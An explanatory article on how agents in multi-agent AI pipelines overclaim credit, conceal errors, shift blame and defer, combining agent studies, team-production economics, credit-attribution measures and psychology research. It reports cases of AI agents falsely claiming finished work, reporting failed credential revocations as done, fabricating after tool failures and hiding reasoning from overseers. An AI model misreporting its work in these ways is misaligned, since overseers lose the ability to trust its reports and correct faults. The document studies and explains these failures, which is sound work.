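# Credit seeking and blame shifting among agents in multi-agent AI pipelines

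## How agent teams work, and what counts as claiming credit or shifting blame

Credit seeking and blame shifting are two ways an agent in an AI team can give an inaccurate account of what it did. An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools and messages. Developers now combine agents into teams that write software, search the web and draft documents. One agent assigns the parts, the others report back, and a person at the end reads a short account of the result. If an agent claims more than it did, leaves out a failure or blames a teammate for its own mistake, that person may have no easy way of noticing. People in organisations do all of these things, which is one reason researchers looked for them in AI agents. The comparison can mislead, though, because an agent can make the same false claim as a self-serving employee without having anything like the employee's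 reasons.

### From request to merged result

On its own, a language model turns text into text. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop built around such a model. On each turn, the agent takes in an observation, retrieves what it needs from memory, reasons, plans, picks an action, uses a tool to carry it out, and stores the result.

A team divides a task among agents. The *orchestrator* is the agent or program that splits the task, assigns the parts and collects the results. A *subagent* receives one part and reports back. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes how such a team handles a request, such as one for a list of companies that make AI agents. The orchestrator plans an approach and saves the plan to memory, because the system cuts off working text beyond 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece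 of one). It then writes a handoff message for each subagent. Each subagent runs searches, evaluates the results, adjusts its next query and returns its findings. The orchestrator merges these and either sends out more subagents or stops. A last agent adds citations before the user gets the text.

Faults can arise at the handoff, before any subagent starts work. Anthropic found that a subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. Early versions of the orchestrator sent instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. A subagent with vague instructions can follow them exactly and still deliver the wrong thing, and an observer who sees only the output will probably blame the subagent.

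Software teams are organized the same way. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used one project-manager agent and eight coders. The manager read the task, explored the existing code, split the job into eight modules and gave one to each coder. The coders could not message one another. Each worked in its own *context*, the text a model is given to work from, but all saved their files to a shared folder.

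### Why overseers mostly see reports

A *report* is what an agent says it did. A *trace* is the step-by-step record of the run, including inputs, outputs, tool calls and their results. Orchestrators usually read reports, by design. In Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, a subagent works in its own context and "returns only the summary", according to the manual *Create custom subagents*. Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation* describes the same arrangement in a rival product.

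Summaries save room in the main conversation. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, a programmer running several background agents accepted a suggestion to check on them. The tool copied one agent's entire transcript, tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning and tool output, into the main conversation. A Claude Code subagent can start subagents of its own, down to five levels, and only the topmost summary returns to the main conversation, so a test result from the bottom level may have been retold several times before a person reads about it.

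The trace usually still exists, but somebody has to read it. Claude Code, for example, stores each subagent's transcript in a separate file and by default deletes it after 30 days. When users of Anthropic's research system complained that agents were missing obvious information, the engineers could not tell whether bad queries, poor sources or failing tools were responsible until they added full tracing. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) points out that when a pipeline crosses company boundaries, whoever investigates a fault rarely has a full trace and works from the reports that each agent filed.

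Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, put the gap into a formula. Let *g* be the user's goal, *τ* the full course of the run, and *R* the final report. A function Φ returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. "Upward deception" occurs when

Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*).

Since Φ has only two values, this can happen only when the report reads as a success and the run was a failure. The definition doesn't assume malice, which is a strength, but it is coarse. An agent that finishes its task and then exaggerates its share of the work scores 1 on both sides, so the formula misses credit inflation. For a team, it also doesn't identify whose part of the report was false.

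### Four behaviours

*Overclaiming* means stating a larger or more successful contribution than the evidence supports. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files and compared their final responses with their transcripts. An agent that claims to have read a file it never opened has overclaimed, regardless of its intent or the quality of its review. They call it an omission if the agent neither mentions the gap nor claims full coverage, and an admission if it mentions the gap. They don't count it as overclaiming when an agent opens a file, sees one line and reports that it reviewed the file, because a targeted search can be a legitimate way to work, though many readers would take "reviewed" to mean more than one line.

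*Error concealment* means leaving out or covering up a failure that the agent had the information to report. In an example from *DecepEval* (2026), an agent was assigned to revoke login credentials, but its tools failed. The agent correctly noted that it could not reach the system and did not know whether the credentials still worked, then reported the revocation as completed. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), the most harmful faults return a plausible fragment of the data, which the agent does not question. An agent that reports on such a fragment has concealed an error only if its context held some sign that data was missing. Engineers also use a wider category, "information withholding", which *EDGE* (2026) defines as failing to share information that other agents need, including useful facts as well as failures.

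*Blame shifting* means assigning a fault to another party when the evidence points to oneself or is undecided. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a task in which one stage retrieves evidence and an agent in the next stage uses it to answer a question. If the evidence contained everything needed and the answer was still wrong, the fault lies in the reasoning, and an agent that blames missing evidence is shifting blame. They also describe an ambiguous case in which a program times out, the agent that ran it suspects the server, and the agent that reviews it suspects the code. Either could be right, so the first agent can fairly name the server as a possible cause, but the evidence doesn't support naming it as the actual cause.

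Handing over a repair differs from shifting blame, because an agent can say who should fix a problem without saying who was at fault. Srinivasan and colleagues label an agent's response "deflected" when the agent admits that a harmful result needs fixing but says that a named other agent should fix it. The agent may be right, since developers train agents to stay within their instructions, and an agent that rewrites its teammates' code uninvited can also do harm. Two related labels are "rationalized", for an agent that argues the harm needs no fix, and "silent passthrough", for an agent that saw the harm, said nothing and signed off.

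*Deference* means adopting another agent's position because of who holds it or how many do, rather than because of the reasons for it. Researchers study it mostly in multi-agent debate, where several agents answer, read one another's answers and revise over rounds. An agent defers if, for example, it has the right answer but switches after seeing a list, with no reasons given, showing that three teammates chose another. But an agent may also switch because it reconsidered the question. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) includes a self-reflection control to account for this, and *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that reconsideration and alignment with displayed answers together explain most of the disagreement that disappears in debate. Expertise makes deference harder still to judge. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites studies in which apparent experts overrode an agent's correct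 reasoning, yet following a real expert is often sensible. Deference doesn't directly earn the agent credit, but it is relevant here because the agent ends up on the winning side, and an overseer may then count its vote as independent support.

### Behaviour and motive

All four definitions rely on comparing an agent's statement with a record. This comparison can show that a tester reported "all tests passed" when one did not, but it doesn't explain why. The reason affects what a developer should do about the false report.

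The agent may have made a mistake, such as reading the results of an earlier run, or it may have received no sign of the failure. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, forced a model to call a tool that returned nothing usable. When the reply carried the status "error", the model gave no dishonest answers. When the reply carried the status "ok" around a blacked-out value, 45.3% of answers were dishonest by their measure, which counts false values passed on without warning and refusals that cite an invented restriction. Sometimes the cause is a fault in the software around the model, not a motive. Before version 2.1.199 of Claude Code, a subagent whose run ended on a server error could return the error text as if it were its findings.

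The role assigned in the prompt may also explain this behavior. An instruction to reassure the client may be enough. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 complies more often than recent Claude models with system prompts that ask it to assert things it knows to be false, when it judges them to be low-harm.

Habits learned in training are another possible cause. Smyth and colleagues offer two accounts. In one, graders rewarded convincing reports of finished work because they could not tell them from finished work. In the other, training tasks were so easy that agents always did what they reported, so a model that had learned only to report completion would have seemed faultless until it was given a tedious task. Training often gives a single reward for a whole run, which can reinforce a false statement along with the good work around it. Smyth and colleagues did not test either account,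 but they note that OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

Strategy is the most worrying explanation and the hardest to establish. A strategic agent has access to the truth, anticipates what the reader will believe, and chooses a false report because of what it stands to gain. *DecepEval* found more deception on all three of its tasks when it added an incentive. In one case, to obtain an immediate benefit, an agent cited an authorisation without disclosing that it was no longer valid. This could be strategy, but it could also be a trained habit that incentives trigger.

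These explanations are easier to tell apart when the true cause is known. Arslan planted one defect at a known step in a chain of six agents and ran matching copies without the defect, so every accusation could be checked. The agents constantly named the first step. When the agent at step four does this, it looks like passing the blame upstream, but an agent with a fixed habit of naming step one would make the same accusations even if it had no interest in protecting itself. Arslan therefore says that the study cannot separate sophisticated instruction-following from motivation.

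A better test is to show a model the same case under different identities. Li and colleagues gave a model the same failed run twice and changed only the system prompt, which presented the run either as the model's own work or as work it was auditing. Any change in the verdict is therefore due to the role. But their ambiguous cases have no true cause, so a changed verdict in those cases shows that the model is inconsistent but not which verdict was wrong. The test is more informative when the experimenter knows what caused the failure.

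An agent's visible reasoning, the text it writes before it acts, can rule out ignorance, as it did in the credentials case. Reasoning that shows no sign of knowledge is much weaker evidence that the agent didn't know. *AM-Bench* (2026) scores conduct and reasoning separately, and for several models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, misaligned conduct came more often with partial reasoning than with full reasoning. Models can also control what their reasoning shows, and Anthropic counts Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at doing this in extended thinking.

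### A broken program and four accounts of it

In an invented example, a shop asks a team of four agents for a program that charges customers for unpaid orders. The shop notes in its request that older orders list prices in cents and newer ones in dollars. A planner, acting as orchestrator, gives the work to a coder and a tester, and a report writer prepares the summary for the shop's owner. The finished program charges 140 customers a hundred times what they owe. The owner asks all four agents what went wrong.

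| Agent | Actions in the trace | Report before release | Explanation after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Left the note about cents out of the handoff | "All requirements assigned." | "The plan was complete. The coder misread the prices." |
| Coder | Wrote in its working notes that some prices looked far too high; asked nobody; treated every price as dollars | "Charging module finished to specification." | "The specification did not mention cents." |
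| Tester | Ran twelve tests; eleven passed on made-up orders, and the one on real orders timed out | "All tests passed." | "The server caused the timeout. The pricing error is the coder's." |
| Report writer | Read the three reports; opened no files | "Fully tested and ready for use." | Drafted "the handoff left out the cents", saw that two agents named the coder, and changed its answer to "coder error" |

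The planner overclaimed and then shifted blame, since its own handoff message shows the omission. The coder also blamed someone else, but what it said was true. Its failing was keeping quiet about the odd prices. The report writer passed on a false claim that it had no evidence against. Anthropic has acknowledged that its model Opus 5 can similarly relay subagents' claims without verifying them. The report writer later deferred by changing its answer without a new reason.

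If the timeout message reached the tester's context, its report that "all tests passed" concealed an error. If the test software printed only "11 passed, 0 failed", the tester made a careless inference from a misleading line, and a developer should repair the test software. The trace doesn't show why the test timed out, so we can't tell whether the server caused it.

If the owner believes the summary and has the coder's instructions rewritten, the planner's handoffs stay as they were, and the next missing note will do the same damage. As Qi and colleagues remark, efforts at improvement lack direction without reliable diagnosis. A false accusation can also spoil sound work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents under such accusations and recorded damage even after they had made full use of the evidence, at rates of 7.93% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.15% for a model called Hy3.

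The owner has also learned to doubt the coder and trust the tester, so the next "all tests passed" will get less scrutiny than it should. If a developer then trains agents on the run and uses the summary to judge who did well, the training will penalise the one agent whose explanation was true and reward the tester for a sentence that hid the fact that nobody had completed one of the tests.

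## What theory predicts about shared work and shared reward

The shop owner in the example has one finished program, four reports and no easy way to tell who did what. Economists call this situation *moral hazard in teams*. Several people produce one result, an outsider can't observe how much work each put in, and each does better by leaving some of it to the others. Their theory is about effort, not honesty, but a member who did little has an obvious reason to appear to have done more.

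### Why splitting the result weakens effort

Suppose three agents split their output equally. Each can choose to work, which adds 9 to the output but takes 4 from the agent that does it. The team gains 5 overall each time an agent works, but that agent gets back only a third of the 9, which is 3, and bears the whole loss of 4, so it holds back. If all three work, each ends up with 5. If one stops while the other two keep working, it ends up with 6 and they end up with 2 each.

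A cleverer way of dividing the output might seem to solve this. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström proved that none does, given certain premises. Border (2004) sets them out in notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*:

1. The team has at least two members. Each chooses its own effort, and each further unit of effort costs it at least as much as the last.
2. More effort from any member raises the output, though each further unit adds no more than the last.
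3. Members care only about their own pay and their own effort.
4. Nobody can observe individual effort, so pay can depend only on total output.
5. The payments always add up to exactly the output.
6. The team does best when every member makes some effort.

Under these premises, no rule for sharing the reward makes the team's best effort levels an *equilibrium*, a state in which no member gains by changing its own effort while the others keep theirs the same.

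The proof relies on nobody knowing who slacked. In the example, output drops from 27 to 18 when one agent stops working. To deter this, the rule must cut the slacker's pay by at least the 4 it saved by not working. Since any of the three could be the slacker, the rule must cut everyone's pay by at least 4, or at least 12 in total. But total pay must equal output, which fell by only 9, so the rule can't cut pay by that much.

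If effort cost 2 instead of 4, the equal split would work, but only because effort in this example is all or nothing. Holmström's agents can also reduce their effort slightly. At the team's best effort levels, the last bit of effort adds exactly what it costs, so an agent who withholds it saves as much as the team loses. To deter this among three identical members, the rule must cut each member's reward by the full loss, taking back three times what the team lost.

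One solution is to drop the fifth premise. Each agent gets 8 if output reaches 27 and nothing otherwise, and an outsider keeps whatever is left, which is 3 if everyone works. An agent that slacks now saves 4 but loses 8. *Contract Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2016) calls this outsider a "budget breaker" and treats the need for one as a reason why firms have outside owners. But if two agents idle, the third can't reach 27 alone and does best to idle too. The outsider also profits from failure, since it keeps 18 when one agent slacks. And *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that such a contract does not generally secure the best effort levels from members who dislike risk.

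The fourth premise matters more for AI teams. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, a later reply to Holmström, an efficient rule that distributes exactly the output generally exists if the overseer can measure enough separate outputs. For three members with one kind of effort each, two outputs are enough. A trace of an agent pipeline provides far more than two measurements, so Holmström's premise holds for AI teams mainly because overseers read reports instead of traces. Reports don't replace these measurements, because an agent can say "I did the work" just as easily when it didn't, and a rule that rewards this claim will reward all three members.

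### Truthful claims that add up to 150%

Even an overseer who has read the whole trace needs a way to divide the credit. The natural starting point is an agent's *marginal contribution*, the difference between the team's result with that agent and without it.

In a hypothetical team, a planner, a writer and a tester produce a document scored out of 100. The writer alone would score 60, the planner and writer together 80, the writer and tester 70, and all three 100. Any group without the writer scores 0 because it produces no document. Removing the planner from the full team lowers the score by 30, removing the writer lowers it by 100, and removing the tester lowers it by 20. These *leave-one-out* contributions add up to 150.

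The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a team's score among its agents so that the shares always sum to the total. Each agent's share is the amount it adds to the score when the agents join one at a time, averaged over every possible joining order.

| Order of joining | Planner adds | Writer adds | Tester adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, writer, tester | 0 | 80 | 20 |
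| Planner, tester, writer | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Writer, planner, tester | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Writer, tester, planner | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Tester, planner, writer | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Tester, writer, planner | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 13.3 | 78.3 | 8.3 |

The planner can truthfully claim that the score would have been 30 points lower without it, although its Shapley share is 13.3, and the writer can just as truthfully claim that there would have been no document. These claims overlap because the planner's and tester's work has value only if there is a draft, so removing the writer also removes their contributions. Claims that total more than 100% therefore do not by themselves prove that any agent overclaimed, and the same caution applies to research on people. But if the overseer asked each agent for its share of a fixed 100, such a total does show an error.

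Truthful claims of credit can also add up to less than the team achieved. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) describes two agents that answer the same question and a router, a program that picks one of their answers. If both agents are right, removing either one doesn't change the result, so each has a contribution of zero even though the team succeeded.

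They also proved that one fixed number per agent can account for every group's result only if the agents never interact. The planner above adds nothing alone, 20 when it joins the writer, and 30 when it joins the writer and tester, so no single number describes its contribution. An overseer can test the claim "Without my plan the score would have been 70" by rerunning the task without the plan, but somebody has to define "I did a third of the work" before it can be tested. Testing every group soon takes many runs, since three agents form 7 possible groups and ten form 1,023.

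Results alone are not enough to determine whether an agent's actions affect the outcome. Ben-Gal and Tong constructed two systems with identical agents and identical patterns of success, but one agent's actions affect the outcome in only one of them.

### Who is responsible for a failure

Blame raises the same difficulty. If three reviewers all approve a faulty program and any one of them could have stopped it, each can point out that the other two also let it through. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure for such cases. An agent's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome is

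1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome hinged on that agent. If the agent is not a cause at all, its degree is 0.

In a 6–5 vote, every voter on the winning side is decisive, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch before any one voter became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/6. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) cites evidence that people allocate responsibility in roughly this way. Like leave-one-out contributions, the degrees needn't add up to 1. In the close vote, the six winners' degrees total 6. The three reviewers each have a degree of 1 if a single objection would have stopped the program, and 1/2 if it would have taken two.

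Chockler and Halpern define *blame* separately, as the responsibility an agent should have expected to bear given what it knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. An auditor can therefore find that an agent caused a failure and still blame it very little, provided the trace shows what was in the agent's context. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intention out of their definitions.

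Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, use a stricter test, under which an agent is responsible only if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Suppose that fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it. If both do, both are responsible, because either could have saved the fish by abstaining. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion. Psychologists use "diffusion of responsibility" differently, for the tendency of each member of a group to act less because others could act. In a *responsibility gap*, no one is responsible. If a prisoner is spared only when a board and a governor both support clemency, and both refuse, neither is responsible, because neither could have saved the prisoner alone.

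Chockler and Halpern's formula gives the board and the governor a responsibility of 1/2 each, because a single change would make either one decisive. An agent that says "I could not have prevented this" and an auditor who assigns it a responsibility of 1/2 can both be right under different definitions of responsibility. A researcher would need to choose a definition before calling the agent's statement blame shifting.

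The order in which agents act can leave exactly one of them responsible for a failure. Jiang and Naumov describe a dance team, Ann, Bob and Charles, that must field a woman and a man in matching colours. Suppose nobody matches. If all three chose at once, no one is responsible. If Ann chose first, both men are responsible, because either could have matched her. If she chose last, only she is responsible, because she could have matched one of them. An orchestrator that checks everything last and can repair it is in the same position as Ann when she chooses last. But order doesn't help in the clemency case, where a refusal by whoever goes first settles the matter, or in a software pipeline that needs two approvals. Jiang and Naumov also proved that checking a procedure for gaps or diffusion of responsibility is computationally hard in general, even when every agent acts only once in a fixed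 order.

### Whether an agent has anything to gain

A person who exaggerates their part in a success may get a bonus or a promotion. Holmström showed in another model, summarised by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, that career prospects can motivate people even on a fixed wage. Good work in the first period raises what employers will pay in the second. In the second period, no later pay depends on how well people work, so effort drops to the minimum.

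A subagent earns no wage, and its run usually ends with its report, so its whole run counts as the last period. By this argument, it can't gain from credit or lose from blame. It also has no reason to slack unless it prefers to avoid effort.

The reply is that training can shape behaviour as pay does. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This doesn't require the model to have any desire for the score. If claims that work was finished scored well in training, the model may keep making them in unscored tasks, as Smyth and colleagues suggested.

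Rewards that depend on a judge's reading of a report are the clearest danger. Holmström and Paul Milgrom found that when only some of a worker's tasks are easy to measure, strong rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the rest. The Academy cites a field experiment in Chinese factories in which bonuses per piece raised output and lowered quality. An agent's report is easier to measure than the state of the files, so the theory predicts that rewarding the report will draw effort away from the files.

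The argument that shared rewards cause free-riding is weaker for AI agents because a training reward isn't money, so a developer can give the full 9 to each of the three agents instead of splitting it. Each then gains 5 by working, and Holmström's fifth premise no longer applies. Ben-Gal and Tong proved that giving every agent the full reward pushes each of them, on average, in the direction that improves the team. But this training signal is noisy, because an idle agent on a winning team gets the same reward as the agents that did the work, and it takes many runs for such luck to average out.

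Theory again predicts free-riding if effort lowers an agent's own payoff and agents split the benefit. In *Everyone Contributes!*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) start from a game in which contributing nothing is an equilibrium, and they use the text a model generates as a measure of effort. They add an extra reward that grows with both the agent's own score and the team's, which makes full participation the only equilibrium under their assumptions. This reward requires an evaluator to score each agent's output separately, which Holmström's fourth premise rules out. They acknowledge that language models are not perfectly rational.

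Rewarding only the agent whose answer the system picks teaches credit seeking most directly. In Ben-Gal and Tong's example, the router picks agent 1 with probability 0.8. When both agents are right, agent 1 contributes nothing but receives an average reward of 0.8. They proved that such a rule trains each agent to increase its reward from being picked, at its competitors' expense. The bias disappears if the router ignores the answers' content, but if the router favours confident-sounding answers, agents will learn to sound confident.

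### Training each agent on its own contribution

Several researchers have tried to reward an agent for what it changed. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, trained pairs in which a "Thinker" writes out some reasoning and a "Solver" gives the final answer. They also had the Solver answer alone, and based the Thinker's reward on the difference:

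Δ = *R*(with the Thinker) − *R*(without the Thinker).

A Thinker gets zero if its partner would have been right anyway, and a negative score if it leads its partner to a wrong answer. The method can't score the Solver this way, because without the Solver there is no answer. Instead, the Solver's reward combines the team's result with its solo result.

The gains were small. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, four models scored between 1.0 and 2.2 points higher than with a shared reward. On AMC23, three of them gained 10 points or more and the fourth lost 12.5, but each problem there is worth 2.5 points, so 10 points is only four problems. A fifth model, trained with a different algorithm, scored 84.4% on MATH500, compared with 87.0% under shared reward. The method also uses extra computation, and Li, Tian and colleagues did not give the shared-reward models the same amount.

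Their other method lets the agents rate themselves and each other. An outside check sets the base reward at +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the ratings can move it by at most about 0.2. A high rating raises an agent's reward when the answer is right and lowers it when the answer is wrong. An agent that could guess whether the answer was right would therefore do best to rate itself highly when it was and its partner highly when it wasn't, which is credit seeking and blame shifting on a small scale. Because of the cap, the ratings can't turn the penalty for a wrong answer into a positive reward. The results were also mixed. This method matched or slightly beat shared reward on MATH500 but sometimes fell behind on other tests.

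Ben-Gal and Tong tested whether removing noise speeds up learning. Their agents answered school mathematics problems, a router picked one answer, and only that answer counted. With three agents, rewarding marginal contributions did no better than shared reward. With nine, it did better in 24 of 30 paired comparisons. At one of the higher learning rates, 4 of 10 agents trained on shared reward ended clearly worse than before training, while none of those rewarded for marginal contributions did. This supports the argument that luck becomes a bigger problem as teams grow. The results are weaker evidence about pipelines, because the nine agents never interacted and the router picked at random. Both sets of experiments measured success by accuracy on mathematics problems, so it remains unknown whether agents trained this way give more truthful reports.

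### What models do when the payoffs are explicit

Theory can say where an agent that maximises its own payoff would stop helping, but not whether a given model is such an agent. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, put this to the test with a text game for two. An agent can do its own small task for 0.35, or give that up and pay a fee, *k*, to uncover a hazard in its partner's case and warn the partner. In one version Malenfant scripted the partner, so that helping always brought the team a reward of 1 and not helping always lost it. An agent that receives a share α of that reward gains by helping only if

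α > 0.35 + *k*.

With a fee of 0.10, for example, it needs a share above 0.45, although the team benefits from the help at any share.

Across 3,015 decisions per model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched almost exactly where the formula predicts, with an average error of 0.013. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 came close, with errors of 0.024 and 0.030. Anthropic's Fable 5 didn't switch at all. It helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping left it worse off, although it had understood the payoffs perfectly. Opus 4.8 also helped in 46.3% of such decisions. In their written reasons, the models sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first.

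This evidence does not establish that Fable 5 is selfless. In the full game, with a real partner and no script, it acquired information in 55.6% of cases when the information was free and in 5.6% when the fee was 0.15, and its teams never succeeded at any fee. The results also don't carry over directly to ordinary work, where nobody tells an agent what its share is.

Malenfant also let a program rewrite the models' instructions to raise the game's score. With the new instructions, the model Muse Spark 1.1 went from 22.2% team success to 100%, while its rate of paying for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The model had learned that the most attractive option in the game was always the dangerous one, so it no longer needed warnings. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke this pattern and to zero when he reversed it. With the original instructions, the same model achieved 89.1% and 100%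 in those conditions. An overseer who tracked only team success would have credited the agents with warning each other after they had stopped doing so.

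## What research on people in organisations found

Real people are often honestly wrong about their share of joint work. The workers in Holmström's model know how much effort they made, so any false claim from them would be a lie. Psychologists and economists have tried to separate honest mistakes from boasting and excuse-making, and they attribute their findings to memory, self-esteem, reputation or fear of punishment. Some of these causes could apply to AI agents more easily than others.

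### Honest mistakes about one's own share

For *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution* (1979), Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked both spouses in 37 married couples to rate their own share of household activities such as shopping, child care and decisions about money. Each couple's combined claims came to about 103% on average, according to *Who's Really Doing the Work?* (Schroeder, 2017). Spouses also overestimated their part in starting arguments and messing up the house, which a wish to look good can't explain.

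Ross and Sicoly proposed that people judge their share by how easily examples come to mind, and that their own work comes to mind most easily. The spouses listed more examples of their own contributions than of their partner's, and those with the most lopsided lists tended to claim the most. But a reaction-time experiment in *On the Testability of the Availability Heuristic* suggested that recalling mostly their own examples is not why people claim more than their partners. They may pay more attention to themselves when asked about "your share".

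An agent is in a more extreme position than a spouse, because its context holds every step of its own work and often only a short summary of its teammates' work. If it judges each agent's share by what is in that context, it will overstate its own, even if it has no wish to impress.

If people overlook their teammates' work, they should overlook more of it in a larger team. Schroeder, Caruso and Epley (2016) found in *Many hands make overlooked work* that the shares of work people claimed added up to more in larger groups, both among people who had co-written academic articles and among MBA students. Those claims could partly be true, since contributions that depend on each other can total more than 100%. One of their experiments avoided this problem by using a task in which contributions simply add up, so the true shares total exactly 100%. They randomly assigned 339 museum visitors to teams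 of three or six, and each visitor squeezed a handgrip with a counter as often as possible for a minute. The claims totalled 104% in teams of three and nearly 114% in teams of six.

The error per person was small. The average member of a six-person team claimed about 19%, when the true average was 16.7%. In a three-person team, the figures were 34.7% and 33.3%. An overseer who adds up the claims of a large team can therefore get a total well above 100% even if each person overclaims only slightly.

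Reminding people of their teammates reduces the excess. The MBA students claimed less after just listing the other members of their group. In another experiment that Schroeder describes, Harvard students drew pictures of former teammates before dividing the credit, and their claims for one task totalled nearly 107% instead of 143%. But Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) found in *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups* that members who had contributed a lot were less satisfied and less interested in working together again after considering what others had done. A subagent whose run ends with its report will not collaborate again, so a developer could try the same reminder at little risk.

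Schroeder also reports experiments with word-search puzzles in which a "manager" coordinated the team, much like an orchestrator, while the others searched for words. Managers believed that their teams would have done significantly worse without them, although these teams found roughly as many words as teams with a passive observer. In one experiment, the researchers told managers to sabotage their teams secretly, for example by calling out words that weren't in the puzzle. These managers overestimated the harm they did as much as the others overestimated their help, so they were exaggerating their influence rather than their merit. Workers gave managers less credit than the managers gave themselves, but gave them more credit after watching a video of the managers planning.

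### Claims compared with a record

When team members' claims of credit add up to more than 100%, at least one member has claimed too much, but the total doesn't show who. *(Over)claiming Credit in Collaborations* (Lepper, Mueller-Gastell and Wang, 2023) compared each person's claim with an outside judgement. Teams of three solved a riddle by chat, then each member divided 100% of the credit among the three. Outsiders who had read the chats did the same, and members were paid more the closer they came to the outsiders' average. The 291 participants in the basic version gave themselves 51% on average, while the outsiders gave them 33%. Seventy percent of participants claimed more than the outsiders gave them.

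Forgetting doesn't explain this gap, because the members had the chat transcript in front of them while they divided the credit. Others who made their claims three days later overclaimed by about the same amount. General overconfidence doesn't explain it either, since people who overestimated their score on a science quiz overclaimed no more than anyone else.

The outsiders may have been wrong too, because they could read what members typed but not what they thought. Lepper and colleagues therefore added a task in which teams summed small numbers, so the researchers could count each member's correct answers. Members still claimed between 41% and 44% on average, when the true average was a third. Their errors were about as large when they were asked only to guess what percentage of the correct answers they had submitted, so they probably believed at least part of the excess they claimed.

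Discussion seemed to reduce overclaiming somewhat. When riddle teams could first discuss their contributions and knew that teammates would see their claims, the average excess fell from about 18 percentage points to 12.5. When claims in the arithmetic task were public, 24% of members ranked themselves too high after a discussion and 43% did so without one, though only 51 people took part in the version without discussion. Vague questions drew the least informative answers. Almost 40% of the people who gave themselves none of the credit still agreed that "I was helpful."

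These participants earned more by being accurate, whereas Kinnl, Möller and Walter (2023), in *Borrowed Plumes*, paid some people to exaggerate. Two strangers took turns moving the tiles of a sliding puzzle and could not communicate. The researchers calculated each person's contribution from the moves that brought the solution closer or pushed it further away. After each puzzle, both players claimed a percentage, under one of three payment rules. The main analysis covers 2,456 people and includes only the puzzles their teams solved.

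| What raised a player's bonus | Average claim | Change from the accuracy rule, for equal contributions | Players claiming 100% in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate claim | 55.5% | – | About 3% |
| A higher claim, at no cost to the teammate | 67.2% | +11.4 points | 27% of men, 20% of women |
| A higher claim, paid for by the teammate | 58.4% | +2.7 points | 11% of men, 8% of women |

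Even when paid for accuracy, players overestimated their contribution by 6.1 points. When exaggerating could earn them a larger bonus, the overestimate grew by nearly twice that amount, but by much less if the extra money would come from their teammate. Men and women were equally inaccurate when paid for accuracy, but men exaggerated more when it could raise their bonus.

Someone who cared only about money would have claimed 100% under both other rules, and most people didn't. Of those who claimed 100% at least once, 71% did so every time, so the averages combine consistent exaggerators with a larger group of mostly restrained people. Across all three rules, the correlation between claimed and actual contribution was only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match. Kinnl and colleagues chose a task in which contributions are hard to track, but anyone relying on these claims would have learned very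 little about who did what.

A training reward that rises with the contribution an agent reports would be the closest equivalent of the bonus. The effect of the teammate's loss is harder to apply to AI agents, because it presumably depends on caring about the other person or about fairness.

### Who gets the blame

People tend to explain their successes by their own lasting qualities and their failures by other things, a pattern called the *self-serving bias*. Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004), in *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?*, combined 266 studies and found an average difference of 0.96 standard deviations between explanations of good and bad events, which is large for psychology. The difference was 1.05 in American samples, 0.30 in Asian samples and 0.21 among people with depression.

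The usual explanation is that people protect their self-esteem. The weak effect in depression fits this but doesn't prove it. In *Self-Serving Biases in the Attribution of Causality* (1975), Dale Miller and Michael Ross offered an explanation that doesn't require self-esteem. People intend and expect to succeed, so they credit their plan when the result matches it and look for something that interfered when it doesn't. An agent could reason the same way, since its context often contains a plan it wrote and judged sound.

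The size of the bias also doesn't measure how often people accuse others falsely, because a person who attributes a success to effort and a failure to bad luck may be right both times.

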